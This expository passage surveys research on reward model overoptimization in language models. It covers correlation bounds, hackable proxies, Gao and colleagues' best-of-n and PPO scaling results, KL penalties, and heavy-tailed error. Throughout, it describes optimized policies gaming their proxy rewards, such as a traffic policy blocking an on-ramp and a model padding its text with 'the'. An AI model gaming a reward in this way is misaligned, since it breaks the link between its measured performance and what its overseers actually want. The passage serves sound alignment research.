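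They found this pattern in five settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing, a small gridworld and a language model. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the gold reward is a short commute. The two are correlated among ordinary drivers, but the optimized policy parks a car on the on-ramp so that highway traffic never has to slow down. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters and the gold model had 8 billion. Unrestrained optimization lowered gold reward from 16.4 to 9.2. These results show that a correlated proxy can fail, but they don't measure how often it does. In all settings except the language model, the experimenters chose training configurations that would produce reward hacking.

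Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in gold reward. Let G and P be the gains in gold and proxy reward over the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

G ≥ (1/r) · (P − √(1 − r²) · √χ²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (new probability / old probability) − 1 under the optimized policy. It grows much faster than KL divergence when the policy makes rare responses common.

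The bound guarantees an improvement when P/√χ² is greater than √(1 − r²). If we write r as cos θ, then √(1 − r²) is sin θ, and the condition, like the stopping rule, compares proxy gain per unit of distance with the sine of an angle. But Laidlaw and colleagues compare the optimized policy with the base policy, whereas Karwowski and colleagues compare each policy with the one before it. The correlation bound therefore concerns the fall below the baseline, and the stopping rule concerns the peak.

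Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case directly. Among all gold rewards with correlation r, the smallest possible gain is

r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²).

This expression becomes negative exactly where the guarantee of Laidlaw and colleagues ends. Beyond that point, some gold reward with the same correlation would be below its baseline.

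The three-response example illustrates both conditions. Its correlation under the base policy is 0.88, which gives a threshold of 0.478, and its baseline is 0.743.

| Samples | P | √χ² | P/√χ² | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.808 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.844 |
| 18 | 1.05 | 2.15 | 0.49 | 0.748 |
| 19 | 1.06 | 2.24 | 0.47 | 0.741 |

The ratio crosses the threshold between 18 and 19 samples, just as gold reward drops below the baseline. It does not identify the peak at four samples. But the same ratio computed separately for each added sample, as in the stopping rule, is 0.74 for the fourth sample and 0.46 for the fifth, so it locates the peak correctly.

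### What the starting correlation predicts

For a single prompt, a positive correlation under the base policy means that gold reward rises at the start of exponential tilting, because the covariance is positive there. With many prompts, gold reward may not rise, because the correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues define pools all prompts. A proxy can have a high correlation by giving higher rewards to easy prompts, without ranking the responses to any one prompt correctly. These differences between prompts don't help optimization, since the policy does not choose its prompts.

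A high correlation also guarantees that gold reward stays above the baseline up to some distance, but the guarantee weakens quickly. Best-of-n has a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) when scores have no ties. If the proxy scores follow a normal distribution, the condition above gives the lowest correlation that guarantees gold reward won't fall below the baseline.

| Samples | Correlation needed |
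|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

The starting correlation does not determine whether gold reward will peak. The exact match in the three-response example was partly luck, because with three responses only two sets of gold rewards share the example's mean, variance and 0.88 correlation with the proxy. One set is 0.90, 0.60 and 0.40, as in the example. The other is about 0.85, 0.61 and 1.43. With the second set, the proxy ranks all three responses correctly and gold reward rises with every extra sample.

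Correlation is closer to a measure of the error's size than of its direction. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean zero and variance one under the base policy, their average squared difference is 2(1 − r), where r is their correlation, whatever the pattern of the errors. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a related result: a learned reward whose mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the gold reward's variance has a correlation of at least 1 − ε with the gold reward. A high correlation limits how much harm the errors can do within a given distance of the base policy, but it does not show whether they point in a harmful direction.

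Gold reward can peak and then decline even when the correlation is close to one. Suppose the bad third response, worth 0.40, appears once in 10,000 samples instead of once in 50, and the other two remain equally common. The correlation rises to 0.999. Under best-of-n, gold reward now peaks at 12 samples instead of four, and falls below the baseline after about 3,600 samples instead of 19.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

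A stricter approach is to require that increasing the proxy never lowers gold reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it and gold reward rank any two policies in opposite orders. They prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies exactly as gold reward does. The geometry makes this plausible because, if the angle between two rewards is greater than zero, moving in some direction across the polytope increases the return under one and decreases it under the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy does not remove this limitation.

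Exceptions exist when the agent has only a finite set of policies. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is safe, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

This definition is too broad to explain a peak. In the version of the three-response example where the third response is worth 0.95, gold reward never falls under best-of-n. A policy that always gives the first response has a proxy reward of 0.620 and a gold reward of 0.900. One that gives the third response 87% of the time and the second 13% has 0.619 and 0.905. The two rewards rank these policies differently, so the proxy is hackable, but best-of-n never moves between them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable proxy need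 not lead to reward hacking. In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, about four-fifths of the data points showed no drop, even though any proxy at a nonzero angle is hackable.

### From small decision problems to language models

The formal framework extends easily to a language model that answers each prompt once. Laidlaw and colleagues treat this case as a decision problem with a single step. For one prompt, the polytope has a corner for every possible response, and cos θ is the ordinary correlation between proxy and gold reward, with all responses weighted equally.

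The equal weighting makes the angle a poor guide to what happens in training, because almost all possible strings of text are ones the model would never write. The angle is misleading even in the original three-response example, where it is exactly 90 degrees, so steepest ascent would not raise gold reward. Exponential tilting does raise it, because it changes each probability in proportion to its current value, and the harmful response starts out rare.

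The algorithm and the base policy therefore matter as well as the two rewards. Shang and colleagues prove a similar point for a simplified softmax policy trained by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO. If the proxy is wrong only about responses with a low enough probability under the base policy, training on it for a fixed time gives almost the same policy as training on gold reward. In their bound, the maximum allowed probability shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is weak for long runs.

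Correlation under the base policy avoids the equal weighting, but it contains little information about rare responses. Liu and colleagues note that it places no constraint on rewards for behavior the base policy never produces. *From Curiosity to Caution* gives a geometric model of how this could happen in language models. In this model, the proxy and gold reward agree on a small set of features and may differ arbitrarily in all other directions, which represent unfamiliar responses.

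Direct evidence from language models is limited but consistent with this. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write short stories. They used the same model as the proxy grader and Claude Opus 4.1, in place of a human expert, as the gold grader. They measured the correlation between the graders within each prompt and then averaged across prompts, which avoids the pooling problem.

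When the proxy used a written rubric, a higher starting correlation usually led to a higher peak in gold reward. This pattern did not hold across types of proxy. Prompts with a few graded examples could also reach high correlations, but they led to overoptimization sooner than rubrics did. Gold reward still soon declined with rubrics that Ye and Benton rewrote later in training, although these had reasonable correlations too. The starting correlation helped to choose between similar proxies, but it did not predict when gold reward would peak.

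Correlation measured during training bears more directly on the shape of the curve. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked it while training a model on legal reasoning with a proxy based on surface features of the text. Over about 15,000 scored responses, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while gold reward stayed flat, with no peak, and the correlation between them stayed near zero. Correlation across successive responses is only a rough substitute for the covariance within each prompt, but the result is what we would expect from the covariance condition.

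## Best-of-n and PPO against a learned reward model

Gold reward stops rising when its covariance with the proxy reaches zero, but that condition alone doesn't determine how soon this happens with a learned reward model. Gao and colleagues measured this by optimizing against proxies of many sizes with best-of-n and PPO. They changed the proxy, the policy, the method and the KL penalty one at a time, so their results can serve as controlled comparisons between the competing explanations of the peak.

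### How the experiment worked

The prompts were instructions for a wide range of language tasks, the same kind that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. The base policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human-written demonstrations. The gold model was InstructGPT's reward model.

In each of the 100,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues labeled the response with the higher gold score as the better one. The labels therefore contained no noise, and any disagreement between a proxy and the gold model came from the proxy's limited data, capacity or training. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing and trained the proxies on the other 90,000. They dropped two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance.

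The gold scores were scaled to a variance of one, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the baseline. The PPO runs used mostly default settings and, except in one experiment, no KL penalty.

Best-of-n needs many samples, but one pool of responses can supply the whole curve. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes a method that draws N responses and ranks them by proxy reward, from worst to best. The response with rank i has the highest proxy reward in a random subset of n with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), because the other n − 1 members must all rank below it. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the expected gold reward for that n. With three responses and n = 2, for example, the weights are 0, 1/3 and 2/3.

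The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. Gao and colleagues list the responses that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Samples | Selected response, in brief | Proxy | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A leaking pipe | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
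| 30 | Something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Gold reward rises, falls and rises again. The gold model also prefers the pothole to the sponge, which is the right answer.

### Why the axis is the square root of KL

Gao and colleagues plot reward against d = √KL. The slopes derived earlier for exponential tilting show why this is a natural choice. A small tilt of strength b raises proxy reward by about b · Var(r) and KL divergence by about b² · Var(r)/2. Eliminating b gives a proxy gain of about σ√(2 · KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy scores under the base policy, so the gain is initially proportional to d.

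Further from the base policy, the same expression, σ√(2 · KL), is an upper limit on the average gain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves this for any reward whose distribution under the base policy has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof for normally distributed rewards. For every positive t, the average gain is at most KL/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2 · KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 · KL).

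Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the exact gain under exponential tilting. It is 1/b times the sum of the two KL divergences between the base and tilted policies, one in each direction. If the proxy scores are normally distributed, the two divergences are equal and the exact gain is again σ√(2 · KL). The square-root rule therefore holds in that case and is an upper bound in many others, although the paper presents its result as a refutation of the rule.

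These results all apply to the reward that the method optimizes. For gold reward, scaled to a standard deviation of one, the same small tilt gives a gain of √2 · ρ · d, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold under the base policy. The initial slope of the gold curve is therefore proportional to that correlation.

### Two formulas for gold reward

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues found that this formula fits well:

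gold = d(α − βd).

For PPO they use

gold = d(α − β log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between proxies and between methods. Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying alternatives on their data, and no theory of reward models predicts them.

The best-of-n formula has passed the stricter test. Gao and colleagues chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the new data agreed with its prediction. The extrapolation was shorter than the increase in n suggests, because d grew only from 2.4 to 3.2.

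Gao et al. chose the PPO formula after seeing all the data. To test it, they fitted its coefficients to the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the base policy. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but the resulting formula extrapolates substantially worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the original formula fits direct alignment methods too, with half the error of a quadratic in KL.

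The evidence that gold reward declines is the part of the data where it actually fell. A good fit alone is not evidence of a peak, because both formulas have a peak whenever β is positive and would predict one even if gold reward were only leveling off. Neither formula can hold indefinitely. In both, gold reward eventually falls toward minus infinity, but best-of-n can never do worse than the base policy's worst response.

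### Where the peaks lie

The slope of the best-of-n formula is α − 2βd, which is zero when d = α/(2β). The slope of the PPO formula is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1. Substituting these distances into the formulas gives the heights of the peaks.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/4β | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
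| Distance d at the return to baseline | α/β | exp(α/β) |

For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 1.25 standard deviations above the baseline. The peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. Gold reward is 1.249 at 1,000 samples and 1.16 at 60,000, so a sixty-fold increase in sampling lowers it only slightly. It would not return to the baseline until 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples.

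Under best-of-n, the gold score reaches its maximum at a distance of α/2β, though Gao and colleagues label α/2β in a caption as the maximum score itself. In the example, the distance is 2.5 and the maximum score is 1.25. The two would be equal only if α were 2.

With the same coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak in the PPO formula is at almost 3,000 nats, compared with 6.25 for best-of-n. With β = 0.5, the PPO peak is at 7.4 nats and has a height of 1.36. The PPO peak is also more sensitive to β because its distance is exponential in α/β. Reducing β by 10% moves this peak from 7.4 to 11.5 nats, but moves the best-of-n peak in the example only from 6.25 to 7.7.

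For both methods, the distance at which gold reward peaks depends only on the ratio of α to β. Halving both coefficients halves the peak's height without moving it, so two proxies can peak at the same distance even though one yields twice as much gold reward. An early peak may reflect either weak initial gains or a steep later loss.

### A larger proxy moves the peak

In the main comparison, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, every proxy trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, and only the size of the proxy changed. As the proxy grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, roughly logarithmically with parameter count. For best-of-n, α also changed smoothly. For PPO, a single value of α fitted every proxy, so the formula implies that a larger proxy gives a later and higher peak.

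The KL divergence at the peak changed with the proxy, which is evidence against the view that the peak marks a safe amount of optimization. A developer who found the best stopping point for one reward model could not reuse it for a larger one.

Comparing larger and smaller proxies does not separate the size of their errors from the direction. Larger proxies generally learned more from the same preference data, so their errors were presumably smaller, but they may also have erred on different responses.

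In the PPO formula, α is the same for every proxy size, and it equals the gold reward at d = 1 because log 1 is zero. If the formula is right there, the proxies with 3 million and 3 billion parameters led to the same gold reward at a distance of one nat and diverged only later. The small proxies' extra errors would then lie mainly among responses that become common as optimization continues. This evidence is weak, since one nat is close to the region where the formula breaks down, and the best-of-n coefficients differ between proxies from the start.

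Some of the benefit of a larger proxy may also come from the choice of gold standard. In the 2023 conference version of the study, Gao and colleagues warn that a synthetic setup gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably grows as the proxy gets closer in size to the gold model. Models of similar size and origin may share errors, and optimization that exploits a shared error raises both the proxy and gold scores.

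### A larger policy peaks at nearly the same KL

Gao and colleagues also kept the proxy fixed and compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with the 6-billion-parameter one. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although they had thought the larger one might overoptimize faster. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same. They found similar results with a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one.

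Taken alone, this result fits both a fixed safe distance and an explanation based on the proxy's errors. The proxy was the same for both policies, so the second explanation also predicts that the peak would barely move when the policy changed, provided that the errors have a similar pattern in both policies' responses. In the previous comparison, the peak moved when the proxy changed. Together, the two comparisons suggest that the peak's position depends more on the proxy than on the policy.

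For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated KL from n alone, so peaks at the same KL are peaks at the same number of samples. Responses that the proxy overrates must therefore make up a similar share of its top-ranked responses for both policies. For PPO, the larger policy had a smaller KL from its initial policy after the same number of training steps. Its peak therefore came after more steps, and someone who measured optimization in steps would conclude that policy size affects when the peak occurs.

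The comparison covers only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues suggest that a larger policy may simply be a better model of the human demonstrations, which would leave the effect of the reward model unchanged, but did not test this.

### The same proxy under PPO and best-of-n

PPO needed more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise gold reward and to reach the point where gold reward began to fall. The KL of best-of-n grows only roughly with log n. Each PPO update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, and without a penalty PPO's KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

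The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, with broadly similar gold rewards for a given rise in proxy reward. PPO at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but its gold reward peaked higher.

If KL divergence determined the decline, the two methods would have peaked at the same KL. The difference in peak height is harder to explain by the amount of optimization or the size of the proxy's errors. Each peak is the best result over all amounts of optimization, so stopping best-of-n at a better point would not close the gap. Both methods used the same proxy, so its errors on any fixed set of responses were identical. The methods can differ in which responses they make more common, and therefore in which of the proxy's errors they encounter.

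This is the study's most relevant evidence about the direction of error, but it is indirect. Gao and colleagues did not examine how the errors varied with gold reward among the responses of the two optimized policies. They also warn that other PPO settings might produce different trends.

### What KL divergence can and cannot measure

If a method samples from the base policy until a response falls into some acceptable set, the KL divergence measures how selective the method is. OpenAI points out that it equals minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base policy. When one response in a hundred is acceptable, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

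Training can also increase KL without selecting for anything that affects either reward. Suppose the base policy makes ten independent stylistic choices in each response, each between two equally likely options that affect neither reward. If training only makes the policy choose the same ten options every time, both rewards stay the same, but the KL from the base policy rises to 10 · log 2, or 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-n reaches with a thousand samples.

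An important change can also produce only a very small KL divergence. If the probability of a harmful response rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100 while the other responses keep their relative frequencies, the KL divergence is only about 0.04 nats. Gao and colleagues make both points in general terms to explain why KL is not comparable between methods, though they found that it gave clean trends within one method.

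Monteiro Paes and colleagues provide evidence that PPO's extra KL is largely wasted. On a safety task and a summarization task, they estimated the highest reward that any policy could reach at each KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO and GRPO, a related reinforcement learning method, remained well below it. A PPO policy at 10 nats may therefore have been optimized less, in effect, than a best-of-n policy at 6 nats. OpenAI, which notes that "not all nats are equal", reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

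Gao and colleagues, like many other researchers, treated the upper bound log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence for best-of-n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that the true value can be much lower. Its simplest example has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n can do no more than always return the better one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

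The formula also overstates the KL in the earlier three-response example. At the example's peak of four samples, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true value is 0.47. At a thousand samples, the policy nearly always gives the third response, which had a base probability of 0.02, so the true KL is log 50, or 3.9 nats, while the formula gives 5.9.

The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the samples. Beirami and colleagues prove that the error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely response. With 60,000 samples, this guarantees a small error only if every response has a probability far below one in 7 billion. Paragraph-long answers may well meet that condition, but an answer such as "A sponge" probably does not. Mroueh extends the bound to a wider class of rewards and proves equality when every response has its own score and the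 scores vary continuously.

The correction can only move the best-of-n peak to a smaller KL divergence, and it doesn't change the number of samples at the peak. It also strengthens the contrast with PPO, because best-of-n used no more KL than Gao and colleagues reported.

### A KL penalty acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty in PPO, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to the base policy, but gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early.

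Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, which is consistent with the amount of optimization being the explanation. But the experiment used only one proxy, so it cannot distinguish between the explanations. A penalty can keep a policy from passing the peak, but in this experiment it did not raise the peak.

With a penalty, the PPO policy earned more proxy reward at the same KL divergence. Gold reward did not increase, so all of the extra proxy reward was error.

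Gao and colleagues had some evidence that the result was particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update also slows the growth of KL. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit limit on KL.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues interpreted α and β using Manheim and Garrabrant's (2018) *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, which distinguishes four ways a measure can fail as a target.

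| Kind | How the measure fails | Role according to Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high measure also selects for the noise in it | Appears in α |
| Extremal | The measure's usual relation to the goal breaks down at extreme values | Mostly responsible for β and the decline |
| Causal | Intervening on the measure or its causes breaks its link with the goal | Would look like the regressional kind |
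| Adversarial | An agent with other goals exploits the measure | Absent, because the models were too weak |

Extremal failure can happen because someone learned the relation between proxy and goal from a narrow range of cases, or because the relation differs outside that range. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds faster than they were built for. For causal failure, they describe a teacher who trains students in test-taking, which weakens the link between their scores on different tests. Their example of adversarial failure is the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

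Gao and colleagues link regressional failure to α because proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d. If a fixed share of the optimization goes to noise, gold reward should also rise in proportion to d, but with a smaller slope. They take the difference between the two slopes as the amount of regressional failure. The β term bends the gold curve downward, and they expect it to come mostly from responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. On this reading, β falls as the proxy gets larger because larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar responses.

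This is an interpretation of two fitted coefficients, and no experiment in the study measured the kinds of failure separately. The 2023 version by Gao and colleagues keeps the interpretation of α but omits that of β. The coefficients may also not separate the kinds of failure cleanly. For PPO, α was nearly the same for every proxy, while for best-of-n it changed with proxy size. Both methods used the same proxies, so α cannot be a property of the proxy alone.

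In the PPO formula, the split between α and β depends on the unit of KL. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats makes every distance d about 1.2 times as large. To describe the same curve, α must become 0.83 · (α + 0.18β). An α that is constant across proxies in nats would therefore vary with β in bits. In the best-of-n formula, a change of unit only rescales each coefficient.

The causal kind is also difficult to apply to best-of-n. Gao and colleagues give the example of answers that are long because they are informative. A proxy that rewards length then produces longer answers of no better quality. But best-of-n only selects among answers that the base policy already gives, and the longer ones are still more informative on average. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal kind for interventions and say that selecting on a misunderstood cause leads to regressional or extremal failure instead.

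The claim that noise alone did not cause the decline has stronger support. Gao and colleagues prove that if gold reward is normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal noise, expected gold reward always rises with proxy reward, so some other kind of error is needed to explain their falling curves.

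## What random error can and cannot produce

A serious objection to treating a peak in gold reward as evidence of directional error is that errors unrelated to gold reward might also produce one. If a reward model adds random noise to the gold reward of each response, some responses in a large pool will score far too high by chance, and best-of-n may select one of those instead of a good response. Whether gold reward then falls depends mainly on how often very large errors occur.

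### Normal noise slows the rise

Suppose the proxy equals gold reward plus noise, the noise is independent of gold, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Gao and colleagues prove that the average gold reward of responses with proxy reward c is then

c · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

Under this lemma, which models regressional failure, gold reward rises linearly with proxy reward, with a slope below one. A second version allows noise of any shape if it stays within a narrow range, but the result is then only approximate.

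For best-of-n, the formula can be combined with the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. *From Curiosity to Caution* notes that this expectation is at most √(2 log n) and approaches that limit as n grows. With gold reward scaled to a standard deviation of one, the averages are as follows.

| Samples | Gold, no noise | Proxy, noise SD 1 | Gold, noise SD 1 | Proxy, noise SD 2 | Gold, noise SD 2 |
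|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 3.44 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.61 | 1.12 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 8.61 | 1.72 |

In the last two columns, the noise has four times the variance of gold and the proxy misranks 35% of random pairs, but gold reward still rises at every step. The assistant who over-rewarded length produced a peak in gold reward while misranking only 5.5% of pairs.

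Exponential tilting tolerates a much wider range of noise. It multiplies the probability of a response with gold reward g and error e by exp(b(g + e)), which equals exp(bg) · exp(be). If gold and error are independent under the base policy, they stay independent after tilting, and gold reward has the same distribution as if we had tilted on gold alone. Gold reward therefore keeps rising with b, whatever the shape of the noise, as long as the average of exp(be) is finite. The noise adds KL divergence without raising gold reward.

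### How independent noise can produce a peak

Best-of-n is more vulnerable to random error. Suppose half of the base policy's responses are correct and have a gold reward of 1, and the rest have a gold reward of 0. The proxy matches the gold reward, except that a glitch adds a large bonus to one in a thousand responses, whether or not they are correct. Any response with the bonus then outscores every response without it.

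If all glitches add the same bonus, best-of-n still ranks correct responses above incorrect ones among those with glitches. If the bonuses vary so widely that any two differ by more than a point, the response with the largest bonus always has the highest score, and it is correct only half the time.

| Samples | Gold, equal bonuses | Gold, widely varying bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
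| 10 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 100 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| 1,000 | 0.761 | 0.684 |
| 10,000 | 0.993 | 0.500 |

In both cases gold reward peaks at ten samples and then declines. If the bonuses are equal, it recovers once the pool contains many glitches, but if they vary widely, it returns to the baseline and stays there.

So a peak under best-of-n does not prove that the proxy's errors depended on gold reward in the base policy. Selection makes error and gold reward negatively related among the returned responses even when they were unrelated before selection, because a response with a smaller error needs a higher gold reward to reach the same proxy reward.

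With the same errors, exponential tilting produces no peak in gold reward. When the bonuses are all 10 points, a tilt of strength 1 raises gold reward to 0.73, and stronger tilts raise it further. But at strength 1, 96% of the responses contain a glitch, and the glitches account for 6.4 of the 6.5 nats of KL divergence.

### Heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives general conditions for these outcomes. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, and normal distributions are light-tailed.

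Their selection theorems assume that error is independent of gold reward and that only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold are kept. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and gold reward has no upper limit, average gold reward grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than gold's, average gold reward eventually returns to the baseline. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart".

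*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier blog post from the same project, explains the difference. Under a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values above four standard deviations also exceed five. One component alone is therefore extremely unlikely to produce a very high total, which most often combines a fairly high gold reward with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, one extreme value is more likely than two moderately high ones. If the error has the heavier tail, a very high total nearly always comes from a huge error on a response of ordinary quality. At lower thresholds both components contribute, so gold reward rises at first.

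Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, giving the error half the standard deviation of gold in most cases. With normal error, gold reward rose throughout. In five of the six combinations with heavy-tailed error of the same standard deviation, gold reward began to decline after roughly 100 to 1,000 samples, and in the sixth it peaked only near the end of the range. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, gold reward never rose significantly above the baseline. Since heavy-tailed error can cause a peak with a quarter of gold's variance and normal error cannot even with four times gold's variance, the average size of random error is a poor guide to whether gold reward will peak.

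Noise whose tail falls exponentially makes gold reward level off. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) add such noise to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model. They add Gumbel noise to each proxy score and return the response with the highest noisy score. As n grows, this procedure converges to exponential tilting with fixed strength 1/σ, where σ is the noise scale.

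The same mathematics applies if the proxy is gold reward plus Gumbel noise. Best-of-n then converges to a fixed tilt on gold reward. When gold reward is normal and both it and the noise have a standard deviation of one, gold reward levels off at 1.28. If the noise is normal instead, with the same standard deviation, gold reward has already reached 1.77 at a hundred samples.

### Why a KL penalty does not help against heavy tails

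Developers use a KL penalty because they assume that a policy close to the base policy cannot exploit the reward model much. Kwa and colleagues prove that this assumption fails when proxy reward is heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as desired and a KL divergence as close to zero as desired.

A policy can raise its average error by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, so that it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. Raising that frequency to 1% increases the average error by about 15 and requires a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. The policy can get the same increase with 0.0003 nats by producing errors above a million in one response in 100,000. If the error were normal with the same standard deviation, the increase would require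 150 nats.

Almost all of this policy's responses are the same as before, so gold reward barely changes. Kwa and colleagues show that when gold reward is light-tailed, its average must approach the baseline as KL approaches zero. They extend the result to language models, which write one token at a time but receive a reward for the finished text. Any distribution over finished texts corresponds to some such model, so generating text token by token doesn't rule out the construction.

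A stronger penalty does not remove the problem, because the proxy gain can be arbitrarily large while the penalty stays near zero. But the theorem shows only that these policies exist and score well. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL would both grow during training, which might allow gold reward to grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed target, where they expect gold reward to end up near the baseline. They argue for this using a simplified model but do not prove it.

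One experiment tested a KL target by training Pythia-1B with PPO. The gold reward was an ordinary reward model, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Average proxy reward exceeded a billion, and the model's text filled up with "the". The experiment shows that a KL target can fail to contain heavy-tailed error. It does not test independent error, because the bonus favored text full of "the", which is bad text. Clipping the rewards would also have prevented the failure.

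### The tails of real reward models

Whether heavy tails explain the peaks in actual experiments depends on the reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined a reward model based on Pythia-1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

Starling's scores for the Llama texts and the Pythia model's scores for random tokens were both close to normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a slight skew toward high values. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because random tokens are very unlike what a base policy writes.

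Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so the experiment also included a search for token sequences that Starling overrated. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts, and Llama would almost never write it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would raise average proxy reward by only about 0.02, and its KL divergence from Llama would be 13 nats.

These results count against heavy-tailed error as the usual cause of a peak, but they have some limits. Kwa and colleagues infer the tail of the error from measurements of the tail of the proxy reward. A sample of 16,000 responses also provides little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and best-of-n with 60,000 samples depends on such events. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a limited input length can be heavy-tailed, because it can give only finitely many scores. In practice, it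 matters only whether its scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that optimization reaches.

Kwa and colleagues conclude that the declines in gold reward that Gao and colleagues found probably came from dependence between the error and the gold reward, because light-tailed independent error would not have caused them. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open models they examined.

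### Why independent error cannot take gold below the baseline

Even heavy-tailed error has a limited effect if it is independent of gold reward. In replies under *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the authors remark that gold reward cannot end up below the baseline in their model. A short proof gives the same result for every method that reweights the base policy's responses by an increasing function of proxy reward.

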